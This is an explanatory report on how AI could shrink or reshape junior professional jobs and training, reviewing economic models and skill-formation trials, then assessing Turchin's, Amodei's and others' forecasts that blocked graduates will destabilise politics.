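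The formula doesn't include how much work each person does, so if AI makes everyone 25% more productive, the long-run ratio of juniors to seniors is still 2.5. In the short run, however, only the number of juniors adjusts. The firm's 200 seniors can now do 500 tasks instead of 400. That leaves 400 tasks, which need 320 juniors instead of 500.

If AI instead makes juniors learn faster, the shape of the firm changes permanently. When the rate at which juniors become seniors (q) rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the ratio of juniors to seniors falls to 0.83 and the pyramid becomes a diamond. The shape stays the same in the first year, because the faster learners haven't qualified yet. Then 60 juniors become seniors instead of 20, and the firm needs fewer juniors.

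| Illustrative firm with 900 tasks | Juniors | Seniors | Juniors per senior | Juniors hired that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 500 | 200 | 2.5 | 120 |
| Everyone 25% more productive, year 1 | 320 | 200 | 1.6 | 0 |
| The same, year 2 | 334 | 193 | 1.7 | 91 |
| The same, long run | 400 | 160 | 2.5 | 96 |
| Faster learning instead, long run | 265 | 318 | 0.83 | 85 |

The diamond is the better outcome for graduates hoping to reach senior posts. The firm hires only 85 juniors a year, but three in eight become seniors, which makes about 32 new seniors a year instead of 20. In the firm that stays a pyramid, only 16 juniors a year move up. The diamond does make it harder for graduates to get hired, but it may not shut them out of senior posts. However, Friebel and colleagues' main model also implies lower pay for both ranks when learning speeds up.

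PwC's chief AI officer predicted a 50% gain in productivity and speed along with the change of shape. In this model, the productivity gain wouldn't cause a lasting change of shape. The illustrative firm would have 200 juniors and 200 seniors in the first year, but the ratio would then climb back to 2.5 juniors per senior.

### The lost cohort

In the first year after the productivity gain, the illustrative firm hires no juniors. Of its 500 juniors, 380 remain at the start of the year and it needs only 320, so it also dismisses 60. If it avoids dismissals, it still hires nobody in the first year and only about 43 people in the second. Graduates who apply in those years are what Friebel and colleagues call a lost cohort, people who enter the job market during a hiring freeze and miss the training that others get.

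The hiring freeze in the example is short because AI improves only once. If a second 25% gain arrived a year later, the firm would need about 190 juniors instead of 334, and it would again hire nobody. AI has been improving every few months, so assuming a single gain is probably too optimistic about graduates' prospects. Employers that expect another gain also have a reason not to hire before it arrives.

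Friebel and colleagues argue that a lost cohort can help the one after it. A firm that trains too few people runs short of seniors some years later and has to hire a large group of juniors to do the work. Those juniors eventually become a surplus of seniors, which leads to another hiring freeze. The firm can swing between pyramid and diamond staffing structures several times before it settles.

This doesn't happen in the illustration, where the number of seniors falls smoothly from 200 to 160. An extra senior has a 90% chance of still being there next year, but also takes work from two juniors, who together would have produced 0.08 of a new senior. The surplus therefore shrinks to 0.82 of its size each year and never turns into a shortage. In general, hiring swings back and forth only if a senior's output divided by a junior's is greater than (1 − d_h) / (q(1 − d_l)). Here that threshold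 is 22.5, and a senior does only twice a junior's work. At that ratio, swings would require q above 0.56, meaning that most juniors who stayed became seniors within a year.

The number of juniors swings widely in Friebel and colleagues' simulation because of the numbers they chose. In each period, half the juniors and 41% of the seniors leave, and 79% of the juniors who stay become seniors. AI raises a senior's output by about 73% and a junior's by 2%. Under those assumptions, the number of juniors goes from about 43 to fewer than one, then to 40, 26 and 31, before settling near 30.

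If 10% of seniors leave each year, 41% leave in five years, so one period in the simulation seems closer to five years than to one. The length matters because a firm that can adjust its hiring every year corrects its mistakes before they build up. Large swings are more plausible in professions where qualifying takes a long, fixed time and employers recruit well in advance, as American law firms do.

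The baseline model also keeps pay constant after the initial change, so cohorts differ only in their chances of getting a job. In a version where seniors and juniors depend on each other's work, pay varies too. The few people hired during a freeze may reach senior rank when seniors are scarce and well paid. The larger group hired later finds jobs easily but faces more competition for senior pay.

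In a model by Friebel and colleagues, firms hire just enough juniors to finish the current work, even when the model assumes that seniors who rose through the firm are more productive there than outsiders. Firms don't hire extra juniors to avoid a shortage later, because the future value of an additional junior is less than the junior's wage.

### If the work grows, or AI does the seniors' work too

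Junior jobs fall in the illustration because the firm has a fixed amount of work. With 1,125 tasks, 25% more than before, it would keep all 500 juniors. In Friebel and colleagues' model, the amount of work can grow, because lower costs bring down prices and attract new firms. The outcome then depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If they buy a great deal more, the order of events reverses. Firms hire many juniors at first, because seniors take time to train, and may freeze hiring once those juniors have qualified.

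The other doubtful assumption is that AI helps people with their tasks but never does a task on its own. Suppose AI did 450 of the 900 tasks itself. The 200 seniors could do 400 of the remaining 450, leaving work for just 50 juniors. In the long run the firm would have 250 juniors and 100 seniors. The ratio is still 2.5, but there are half as many jobs at each level. If AI did more than 500 tasks, the existing seniors could do the rest, and the firm wouldn't need a junior until enough of them had left.

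If AI can do most senior work by the time today's juniors would have qualified, the expected shortage of seniors won't happen, and neither will the hiring boom that was supposed to help the next cohort. Garicano describes a "supervision threshold" below which people compete with AI and above which they have enough judgement to check and direct its work. He warns that plans to rebuild training can't assume the threshold will stay where it is.

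Friebel and colleagues compared their model with American job adverts from 2018 to 2025, covering 55 technology firms and 605 finance firms. They classed adverts asking for up to two years' experience as junior and those asking for at least six as senior. After 2022, more firms in both sectors advertised no junior jobs, and the ratio of junior to senior adverts fell. In finance, the gap between senior and junior advertised pay hardly changed, which is consistent with faster learning. In accounting, the ratio of junior to senior adverts changed little and the pay gap widened, which is consistent with AI making seniors more productive.

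They think faster learning explains the fall in the ratio more naturally than higher productivity alone, but it is too early to tell. In the illustrative firm, higher productivity alone would still leave the ratio below 2 three years after the shock, on its way back to 2.5. The comparison also starts in 2021 and 2022, when technology firms were hiring unusually many people. And adverts don't show a firm's mix of junior and senior staff, because firms fill many senior posts by promotion.

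### Apprenticeship without routine work to pay for it

A trainee who can't pay for lessons can work in exchange for them. Luis Rayo, who with Garicano developed a theory of such bargains, describes this arrangement in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). The expert trains the novice, who works for a while for less than the work is worth. Because the novice could leave once trained, the expert teaches gradually, so the novice keeps working during the training.

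Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, find that AI affects this bargain in two opposing ways. Novices can no longer earn their keep with work that AI does almost for free. A junior lawyer therefore starts on more advanced work and finishes training sooner, which gives the firm less time to recover what the training cost. But AI also lets a fully trained lawyer do more. Training pays if this second effect is large enough to make up for the first.

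They summarise the balance in an "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. Training is certain to be worthwhile if the ratio is above e, about 2.72. Suppose a novice just better than AI produces $100,000 of work a year and a trained associate produces $300,000. The ratio is 3, and the firm should train. If AI improves so that the novice has to produce $150,000 to beat it, and the associate's output rises to $350,000, the ratio falls to 2.3. The firm can no longer be sure that training pays, even though experts are worth more than ever. (Below e, training may or may not pay.)

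Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, focuses more on which experts novices work for. In Ide's model, novices acquire the skill of the expert they work with, so they would accept very low pay to work for the best. But pay can't fall below zero, and novices can't borrow against skills that a lender can't verify or repossess. The top experts therefore have more applicants than places, and novices can compete only by offering their labour. Ide sees something similar in the long hours that junior staff at leading professional firms accept for their pay.

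When AI does more of the routine work, the best experts need fewer novices, and some novices move to less able experts. All the novices still have jobs, and output rises immediately. But those who move learn less, and later they teach less to their own novices. Ide illustrates this with a case in which machines twice as productive as novices take over about 29% of novices' tasks. Output is 68% higher immediately and 41% higher one period later. After three periods, or roughly thirty years at the discount rate Ide uses, the gain has disappeared, and from then on output is lower than it would have been without the new machines. The example isn't a forecast, but it shows how higher output could hide a loss of good teachers for decades.

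There are some signs that novices are moving to weaker firms. Ide cites press reports that graduates are joining smaller, mid-ranking firms that used to struggle to attract them. The largest law firms hired fewer American law graduates from the class of 2025, while firms with 101 to 250 lawyers hired slightly more. That fits Ide's account, although large law firms had other reasons to cut their intake and mid-sized firms don't necessarily provide worse training.

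Several things could prevent the harm in Ide's model. If AI saves experts enough time, they can take on more projects and so more novices. This works only if AI is much better than a novice and if supervising novices isn't what limits the expert's time. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing does no harm. Experts with fewer novices may also give each one more attention.

Afrouzi and colleagues examine the whole economy instead of a single expert and novice. They assume that managers use AI both to automate old kinds of work and to create new ones. When people learn a great deal on the job, the same technology can lead to either of two outcomes. In the better one, skilled managers create plenty of work for beginners, who become skilled managers in turn. In the worse one, which they call a human-capital trap, firms automate so much that few people learn and nobody can create much new work.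 Firms make about the same profit in both, so workers bear almost all of the loss from ending up in the trap.

These theories lead to different remedies. Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work longer for lower pay after training, that governments could offer grants or loans, or that universities could teach students enough to start above the level of AI. The last seems most reasonable to him. Garicano mentions Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. Ide would protect the junior posts that have the best mentors rather than junior posts in general. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automation and subsidising the creation of new tasks at the same rate. They warn that a tax on AI could backfire because it would discourage firms from using AI to create tasks as well as to automate them.

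None of these models has been fitted to data on careers after 2022, and several of their key quantities are hard to measure. Their most useful point is that the number of junior jobs is a poor guide to training. Junior employment could stay the same while the quality of mentors fell, or drop while the remaining juniors learned more.

### Whether people learn less when AI helps them

In the illustrative firm, the long-run outcome depends on q, the speed at which juniors learn. AI could raise q by explaining things to juniors, or lower it by doing the work they would have learned from. If q halved to 0.025, the firm would need five juniors per senior, so there would be more junior jobs, but only one junior in eleven would ever become a senior, instead of one in six.

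Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The biggest difference was in finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise AI. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

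How people used the assistant seems to have made a big difference. Developers who handed over the whole task finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and scored 39%. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their errors took 31 minutes and scored 24%. People who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it scored 86%. The 26 people were spread over six ways of working, so each average comes from only a few developers, and the ones who asked questions may have been more curious or more able.

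The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, whereas a junior job lasts several years. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience. Beginners might lose more because they have less knowledge to fall back on, or they might gain more from the explanations.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their results with AI had overstated their ability. People who reasoned more for themselves improved more. This is a problem for employers who use junior jobs to find out who is good, because a manager who reads only finished, AI-assisted work may promote the wrong person. IMD also points out that managers usually coach juniors by editing their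 drafts, which no longer works if AI wrote the draft.

Other trials have had mixed results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares 14 experiments that gave some learners AI and then tested everyone without it. In one, students who used AI did slightly better in a physics exam at the end of term, but the difference could have been due to chance. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that Turkish high-school students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better at maths while they had it but worse in the exam, which they took without it.

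Law provides some of the more encouraging evidence. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, discusses a randomised trial with law students. Students who used AI early in a piece of legal analysis did better at later stages, even when they no longer used it, which surprised the researchers.

The most relevant trial for elite careers involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that David Autor and colleagues gave some of them an AI tool for three months. With AI, the quality of their work rose by about a third of a standard deviation, and juniors gained most. The researchers then tested everyone without AI. The lawyers who had used the tool still did 0.32 standard deviations better than the others, so on average they hadn't lost their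 skills.

Most of the lasting gain went to seniors, who were 0.45 standard deviations ahead. Juniors' results became more spread out, with more doing well and more doing badly. The researchers suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn AI's help into lasting skill. If so, AI would add to the skills of people who trained before it arrived and make the results of training more uneven for those who came later. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which appears to describe the same study, two raters would assess each piece of work independently. That makes the quality scores more trustworthy than the lawyers' own opinions would be, but three months is a small part of a lawyer's training.

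Some firms are trying to replace lost practice with simulations. The Signal lists KPMG's TaxSIM, a rebuilt training scheme for auditors at Deloitte, and DepoSim, which six firms are piloting. The figures published so far measure trainees' satisfaction, not whether they became better at the job.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that this is a general weakness of the data. Usage records and employment figures are much better at showing how people apply existing skills than whether anyone is gaining new ones. A fall in q could therefore go unnoticed for years, until firms found that their juniors weren't ready for promotion.

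### Graduates who started in a recession

Evidence on the long-term effects of a bad start comes from people who left university when jobs were scarce. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadian students who graduated in a recession earned less for about ten years than those who graduated in better times. They started at lower-paying employers and partly caught up by moving to better ones. Graduates with more advantages moved sooner, while the less advantaged could be affected permanently.

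Ide summarises other research that connects the losses to what people learn in their first job. Paul Oyer found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and later produced less research. Jaime Arellano-Bover found that people who left education in a poor job market got more formal schooling but had lower skills as adults, and he linked this to young workers learning faster at large firms. He also found that people in Spain whose first employer was large earned more for years afterwards.

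An AI hiring freeze could do more lasting harm than a recession. Graduates recover from recessions partly by changing employers, which requires vacancies for people with a few years' experience, and these now make up a smaller share of American technology job adverts. Recessions also end, but if firms permanently need fewer juniors, graduates who missed out will have to compete with each new class for fewer places.

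In other ways AI could do less harm than a recession. A recession affects nearly every employer at once, whereas young people's employment in jobs less exposed to AI has grown since 2022, so more of them can find work elsewhere. If AI reduces the value of the skills that a junior accountant would have learned, missing the training also reduces lifetime earnings by less than it did in the past, though that is little comfort to someone who wanted to be a partner.

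Studies of recessions also provide little direct evidence about the professional elite, because they mostly measure earnings. A graduate's earnings can catch up with the average after ten years without the graduate ever becoming a partner or a finance director. The number of vacancies at the very top depends mainly on how many senior people firms need, so members of a lost cohort may lose their places to people a few years younger.

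## Forecasts that blocked graduates will destabilise politics

Members of a lost cohort usually bear the loss privately, by earning less or settling for another career. Several writers forecast that AI will create a lost cohort so large and well educated that it will destabilise whole countries. Peter Turchin expects frustrated professionals to organise a revolt. Dario Amodei expects mass unemployment, which he thinks would weaken democracy. Newspaper columnists expect radical students and revolutions like those of the past, while some people around San Francisco expect a permanent underclass too powerless to revolt.

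### Turchin's argument

Turchin began his career in theoretical biology, according to Compact's review of his book *End Times*, and now uses mathematics to look for recurring patterns in history. *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* (Turchin, 2023) applies his theory to AI. He posted the essay on his website on 20 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out.

Turchin begins by comparing American men without degrees to horses. Between 1900 and 1960, engines cut the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million, with no political consequences because horses can't organise. The men have more power than horses, but their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, and Turchin thinks they have managed little beyond voting for populists such as Donald Trump. He thinks popular discontent becomes a revolution only when people from the upper ranks break away and lead it. He calls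 these people counter-elites.

His argument about AI has five steps:

1. Too many people compete for elite positions. A "wealth pump" moves income from workers to the rich and draws more people towards the top, while the number of top positions stays roughly fixed. Turchin calls this elite overproduction.
2. AI removes some of the positions, because it threatens people with advanced degrees.
3. Educated people have the skills and connections to organise.
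4. The losers become a counter-elite, and badly paid workers give them a following.
5. A gridlocked political system fails to relieve the pressure. Instability follows in the short to medium term, which he puts at "say, a decade".

Only the second step is about AI. Turchin believes the others were already in place, so he sees AI as a further shock to a society under strain. He is least certain about the fifth, and writes that he hopes he is wrong. When a reader asked whether a reformer could still win power lawfully in the United States, he replied that it had happened in the Progressive and New Deal eras. To another reader he suggested creating state jobs, turning off the wealth pump, persuading people to leave the rat race and, with a "why not?", colonising the solar system.

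### The index of political stress

Turchin estimates the pressure for unrest with a Political Stress Indicator, written Ψ, which Jack Goldstone first devised to study revolutions in early modern states. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the version for the modern United States:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

- **Mass mobilisation potential**, MMP = (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A. Here w is workers' pay divided by GDP per head, N_urb/N is the share of the population living in cities, and A is the share aged 20 to 29.
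- **Elite mobilisation potential**, EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN). Here ε is average elite income divided by GDP per head, E is the number of people in the elite, N is the population and s is the number of government employees per head. E/(sN) therefore compares the size of the elite with the number of government posts.
- **State fiscal distress**, SFD = (Y/G) × (1 − T). Here Y is the national debt, G is GDP and T is the share of people who trust the government.

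The index multiplies its three terms, so disappointed graduates add little to it in a country where workers are well paid and people trust the government. American workers' relative pay fell by nearly 30% between 1976 and 2016, according to the Dublin Review of Books. That fall alone would raise 1/w, the inverse of relative pay, by about 43%.

Turchin models the elite's share of the population, e = E/N, instead of counting the elite directly. He assumes that this share grows whenever workers' relative pay is below a certain level. He also assumes that the elite split the GDP left after workers' pay, so ε = (1 − wλ)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. Substituting this into the second term gives EMP = e²/(s(1 − wλ)). Doubling the elite's share of the population therefore quadruples the term.

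Suppose half the population works, average pay equals GDP per head, and the elite are 1% of the population. Workers receive half of GDP and the elite divide the other half, so each member gets 50 times GDP per head. If the elite grew to 2%, each would get 25 times GDP per head, and twice as many people would compete for each government post. If instead workers' pay fell by 10%, the mass term would rise by 11%, but the elite's income would rise by 10%, so their term would fall by 9%. The index would rise by only 1% at first, and would rise further once low pay had enlarged the elite.

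The index has no term for technology or for junior jobs. It also approximates the demand for elite posts by the number of people already in the elite, so it doesn't count a law graduate who never gets in. Taken literally, the index would be lower if a technology stopped graduates from joining the elite, because e would grow more slowly. Turchin's warning about AI and blocked graduates extends his theory in words, and the index's track record is little evidence of whether that extension is right.

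That record rests mainly on a forecast from 2010, when Turchin predicted a decade of growing instability in the United States and western Europe, which few people expected at the time. To check it, Turchin and Korotayev counted anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people, and riots, in a database of news events. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, following decades of decline, and Britain showed the same pattern.

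This is still one correct forecast, and it predicted only the direction of change. The unrest was also milder than in the 1960s, when riots outnumbered peaceful demonstrations in the United States. After 2010, demonstrations were five times as common as riots. France, Italy and Spain had very similar increases, although Turchin and Korotayev had no full model for them. Something common to all five countries, such as the financial crisis or social media, might explain the timing just as well as the index does.

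Turchin's models still gave a pessimistic outlook in 2024, according to Mother Jones' *An Academic's Grand Unified Theory on Why Things Are Getting Worse*. Turchin and Korotayev had written in 2020 that turbulence might continue for years because none of the underlying pressures had eased. They wrote this before ChatGPT was released, so unrest in the late 2020s wouldn't by itself show that AI had caused it.

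### American lawyers as the test case

Turchin thinks recent law graduates are the most dangerous group in the United States. He writes that lawyers have led a disproportionate share of revolutions, and lists Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, along with Lincoln and Gandhi. A law degree is also the surest way into American politics for people who aren't very rich. The country went from 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 to 4 in 2010.

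Nearly all of that growth happened decades ago. The number of lawyers rose from 326,000 in 1970 to 574,000 in 1980, according to Legal News' *ABA survey finds there are 1.3 million lawyers in the United States*. The ABA Journal's *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025) reports 1.37 million in 2025, only 5.6% more than ten years before. The population grew about as fast, so the ratio has stayed near 4 lawyers per 1,000 people. The Indiana Citizen (2023) gives that figure for 2020, and LawFuel's *How Many Lawyers Are in the US?* (2026) implies a similar one now.

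The timing of unrest in America fits Turchin's theory poorly. Lawyers per head more than doubled between 1970 and 2010, while riots and demonstrations fell from their late-1960s peak to very low levels. He could reply that pressure builds for decades before unrest breaks out, as it does before an earthquake, the comparison he and Korotayev use. But then the lawyer ratio is little help in predicting when a revolt will come.

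His second piece of evidence is starting pay. The salaries of new law graduates fall into two clusters, and Turchin regards the upper one as the pipeline to elite status. Most people in the lower one, many with $160,000 or more of student debt, will in his view become "failed elite aspirants". The double peak first appeared with the class of 2000, according to NALP, so it is older than most of the technology that is supposed to make it dangerous. Figures from NALP's *Salary Distribution Curves* and, for 2025, from Gray and Taylor show what has happened since:

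| Class | Lower cluster | Share of reported salaries | Upper cluster | Share of reported salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $40,000–65,000 | About half | $160,000 | About 17% |
| 2016 | $40,000–65,000 | Just under half | $180,000 | Almost 16% |
| 2020 | $45,000–75,000 | 49.3% | $190,000 | 21.3% |
| 2022 | $50,000–90,000 | 52.5% | $205,000 and $215,000 | 22.5% |
| 2024 | $55,000–100,000 | 53.0% | $215,000 and $225,000 | 23.1% |
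| 2025 | $60,000–100,000 | 50.0% | $225,000 | 21.5% |

When a reader complained that his salary chart was out of date, Turchin answered that the upper peak was still moving to the right but getting smaller. NALP's figures show the opposite up to 2024, followed by a dip of 1.6 points. (They exaggerate the upper cluster in every year, because large firms report salaries more completely than small ones, and NALP has widened the lower band over time.)

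The lower cluster has also become less bleak. The median starting salary rose 60%, from $62,470 for the class of 2013 to $100,000 for the class of 2025, while consumer prices rose roughly 40%. The gap between the clusters is still very wide. NALP (2026) reports that median pay ranges from $84,000 at firms with up to ten lawyers to $225,000 at those with more than 500. But hiring has shifted towards the largest firms, which now hire about 1,300 more graduates than the smallest. From 2011 to 2013 the smallest hired more than twice as many as the largest.

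The forecast that lawyers who can't find legal work will become revolutionaries should apply most strongly to the law school classes of 2012 and 2013. Only 64.4% of those graduates, who are now around 40, got jobs that required a law licence, compared with 84.6% of the class of 2025. American unrest increased in the years after the 2012 and 2013 classes graduated, but Turchin doesn't say how many of its leaders were lawyers.

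The 44% comes from a 2023 Goldman Sachs report, which estimated that AI could automate that share of legal work, more than in any other field except office and administrative support. It measures exposure to AI, with the limits described earlier, and is not a forecast of lost jobs. One of Turchin's readers suggested that AI would mostly replace paralegals and support staff. Another expected AI to produce dozens of new legal arguments in every complex case, which could make more work for lawyers.

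Turchin's decade runs to about 2033. Three years in, the share of law graduates in lawyer jobs is at a record high and the lower cluster is slightly smaller than it was a year ago, the opposite of what his argument implies for this stage. However, the largest firms have cut their intake, and that change would matter most to him if it continued.

### Four objections

Peter Mott, commenting under the essay, objected that the United States and Britain don't have enough angry young people for a revolution. Turchin agreed about the numbers. He wrote that the number of people in the most dangerous age group peaked in the late 2010s and is now falling, but that youth is "not the most important driver". This is consistent with his formula, in which a 10% fall in the share of people in their twenties lowers the index by 10%, but a 5.4% rise in the elite's share of the population cancels that effect.

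Mott's other objection was that today's discontented have grievances but no revolutionary programme or shared picture of a better future. He quoted Goldstone, the originator of the theory, who now says he understated ideology's part in starting revolutions. Goldstone wrote that without a story of injustice and change, people in distress may grumble or protest but won't unite. Turchin's reply dealt only with the age structure. His index has no term for ideas, and blocked graduates don't obviously share any. A former law student and a former programmer may both be angry with AI companies but have no other political views in common.

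Another problem is that historians tend to study revolutions that happened. Suppose 80 societies had too many aspirants and 20 of them collapsed. Anyone who examined only those 20 would find elite overproduction every time, although the risk of collapse was one in four. Turchin and Korotayev accept that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had used the same data to build the theory. They reply that later researchers tested it on new cases, such as the Wars of the Roses and the fall of the Roman Republic. That answers the circularity objection, but nearly all of their roughly twenty cases are still crises. One exception is Chartist Britain, where mass protest didn't lead to revolution. To support the claim that revolution or civil war is the "usual outcome", Turchin would need a list of the societies that had too many aspirants and avoided both.

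The last objection is about who counts as elite. A reader, Steven Johnson, doubted that a law degree alone puts anyone in the elite, and thought wealth, family and military rank mattered more. He noted that many famous politicians with law degrees hardly practised. Turchin's own usage varies between the essay, where the aspirants are law graduates, and the index, where the elite are everyone who shares the income that doesn't go to workers. Some of his followers include anyone with a degree. The United States has 1.37 million lawyers but tens of millions of graduates, so the size of the supposed surplus depends heavily on the definition.

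The list of lawyers who led revolutions has a similar weakness. It includes Lincoln, who had a successful practice, was elected president, and faced a rebellion rather than leading one.

### Comparisons with past revolutions

Adrian Wooldridge, a Bloomberg columnist, calls an alienated educated elite "social dynamite" in The Royal Gazette's *AI waging war on white-collar jobs* (2025). He cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington's rule that the better educated the unemployed are, the more extreme their behaviour. Wooldridge's examples are the French and Russian revolutions, the Nazi Party and the Arab Spring.

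The historical precedents for these forecasts involve different kinds of people. In Wooldridge's account, the Arab Spring's leaders were graduates who couldn't find secure jobs, which fits the fear about AI well. The Nazis recruited from an educated middle class whose savings had been eroded by inflation, and perhaps a quarter of German professors, who already belonged to the elite, joined the party. If Germany is the right comparison, governments should worry more about established professionals losing their positions than about graduates failing to get them. So far, payroll records show little harm to experienced workers.

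Wooldridge also mentions the youth-led anti-government protests of 2025 in Indonesia, Nepal, Peru, Morocco and Madagascar, and suggests another "spring" may be coming. He doesn't claim that AI caused the protests, and all five countries have much younger populations than the United States. He acknowledges that Western countries have stronger defences against disorder than France had in the 1780s, and that educated people will benefit from cheaper wills and accounts.

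The economic forecast in the same column, taken from a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, is modest. The paper projects that over the next decade, demand relative to mid-wage jobs will fall by 0.29% a year for professionals and 0.59% a year for managers, or about 3% and 6% in total. If these figures are right, AI will give few professionals grievances serious enough to drive a revolution.

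Other commentators predict specific kinds of politics:

- **Campus radicalism.** Kotkin (2025), in *AI is Killing Jobs and Fueling Campus Radicalism*, expects degree holders to become an "assertive and angry class", especially young women with humanities degrees.
- **A turn to economics.** The Spectator's *How AI will reignite woke* predicts that AI will at first intensify the identity politics of graduates competing for status. As jobs disappear, left and right will both turn against large institutions and the economic system.
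- **Redistribution.** Stuttaford (2026), in *'Elite Overproduction' and Disappointed Aspirations*, expects the surplus elite to demand wealth taxes and more public spending, partly because someone has to run the new programmes. He thinks disappointment helped Zohran Mamdani become mayor of New York.
- **National breakdown.** Small Wars Journal (2025) applies Turchin's theory to AI and warns that a collapse in elite employment could be catastrophic for the United States.

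None of these forecasts gives a date or a number, so it is hard to say what should be visible by now. Kotkin's examples, the pro-Palestinian campus protests and the Los Angeles riots, came before his forecast and were about Gaza and immigration raids. He also reports that college enrolment has fallen by about 15% since 2011, which should eventually reduce the surplus of graduates that worries him. Stuttaford's forecast is the best supported, since Mamdani did win, but it describes ordinary electoral politics. Finding out whether disappointed graduates voted for him would require studies of voters.

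### Amodei on jobs and unemployment

In his best-known forecast, made in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. He said democracy depends on ordinary people having "leverage through creating economic value", and he worried about what happens when they lose it. This is almost the reverse of Turchin's fear of the power that educated people have, because Amodei fears that they, and everyone else, will end up with too little.

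He has changed his emphasis several times since. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, says AI will "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This is a weaker claim than saying AI will eliminate them, but the essay also calls AI a "general labor substitute" that could create a lasting underclass. Fortune (2026) reports that he told billionaires they would get a bad tax "designed by a mob" if they didn't support a well-designed one.

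By May 2026 Amodei was more hopeful. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he borrowed an argument from the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok. In the 19th century William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal, because people found new uses for cheaper power. In the same way, if AI does 90% of a lawyer's job, the lawyer can spend all day on the remaining 10% and serve ten times as many clients. The number of lawyers will then fall unless clients want about ten times as much legal work. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so markets may not have time to adjust. Lichtenberg points out that extra demand could benefit partners while first-year associates lose their document review work.

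In June he again warned of significant, lasting job losses. That month Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework with responses for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and worse. At around 10%, the company would support rules that slow the replacement of workers, and payments to new entrants who have looked for work for some time without success. In September, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported three levels of disruption that Anthropic had outlined for the American job market. The headline figure was a loss of one in five white-collar jobs in four years. That is much milder than the 2025 forecast, although it covers all white-collar jobs, not just junior ones.

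Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, disagrees with his chief executive about the near term. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, reports McCrory's finding that workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude had not seen a relative rise in unemployment. McCrory thinks this is because AI's abilities are uneven. There is no occupation in which it can do every task, and complex work still needs someone to direct it and catch its mistakes.

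| Date | Forecast from Anthropic | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with 10–20% unemployment, in one to five years | The one-year version has failed. The five-year version runs to May 2030 |
| January 2026 | AI will disrupt half of those jobs in one to five years | Too early. The period begins in January 2027 |
| July 2026 | Unemployment won't be noticeably higher in a year because of AI | On course, and due in July 2027 |

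American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), so reaching even 10% by 2030 would take a sharp change in trend. Junior jobs are also disappearing too slowly to meet the five-year forecast, if the rate stays constant. Losing half of them by May 2030 would mean losing about ten percentage points a year, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs fell by only 3% in the year to July 2026.

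Amodei never said the rate would be constant. In 2025, Axios reported a common view that the change would come "gradually and then suddenly, perhaps next year". The sudden change hasn't arrived, but AI is improving quickly, so a slow start is only weak evidence about 2029.

McCrory's evidence is stronger against mass unemployment than against the loss of junior jobs, which can decline in number while unemployment holds steady. He accepts that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI has weakened, and that standard economic models allow for something like the upheaval Amodei fears if AI begins to automate innovation.

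Edwards, an economist interviewed by Platformer, objects that people who forecast mass job loss dismiss American workers' ingenuity and resilience. But Edwards still thinks the country should prepare, because it is badly equipped to help people already out of work. Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing that his product is powerful. When critics accuse him of hype, he asks what happens if he is right.

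### A permanent underclass

The phrase "permanent underclass" refers to the fear that AI will end social mobility for good. People who own or control AI when it overtakes human workers would stay rich, and nobody would pay for everyone else's labour. A graduate who had not joined the elite by, say, 2030 would never get another chance, and neither would their children.

In Turchin's terms, this forecast puts graduates in the position of the horses, and it doesn't depend on a revolt. Samuel, one of Turchin's readers, argued that elites have mattered because rulers need people with guns to obey them, and that rulers with armed robots would no longer need anyone's loyalty. If so, the educated would lose the power to organise effectively, and both Turchin's third step and the revolution would fail.

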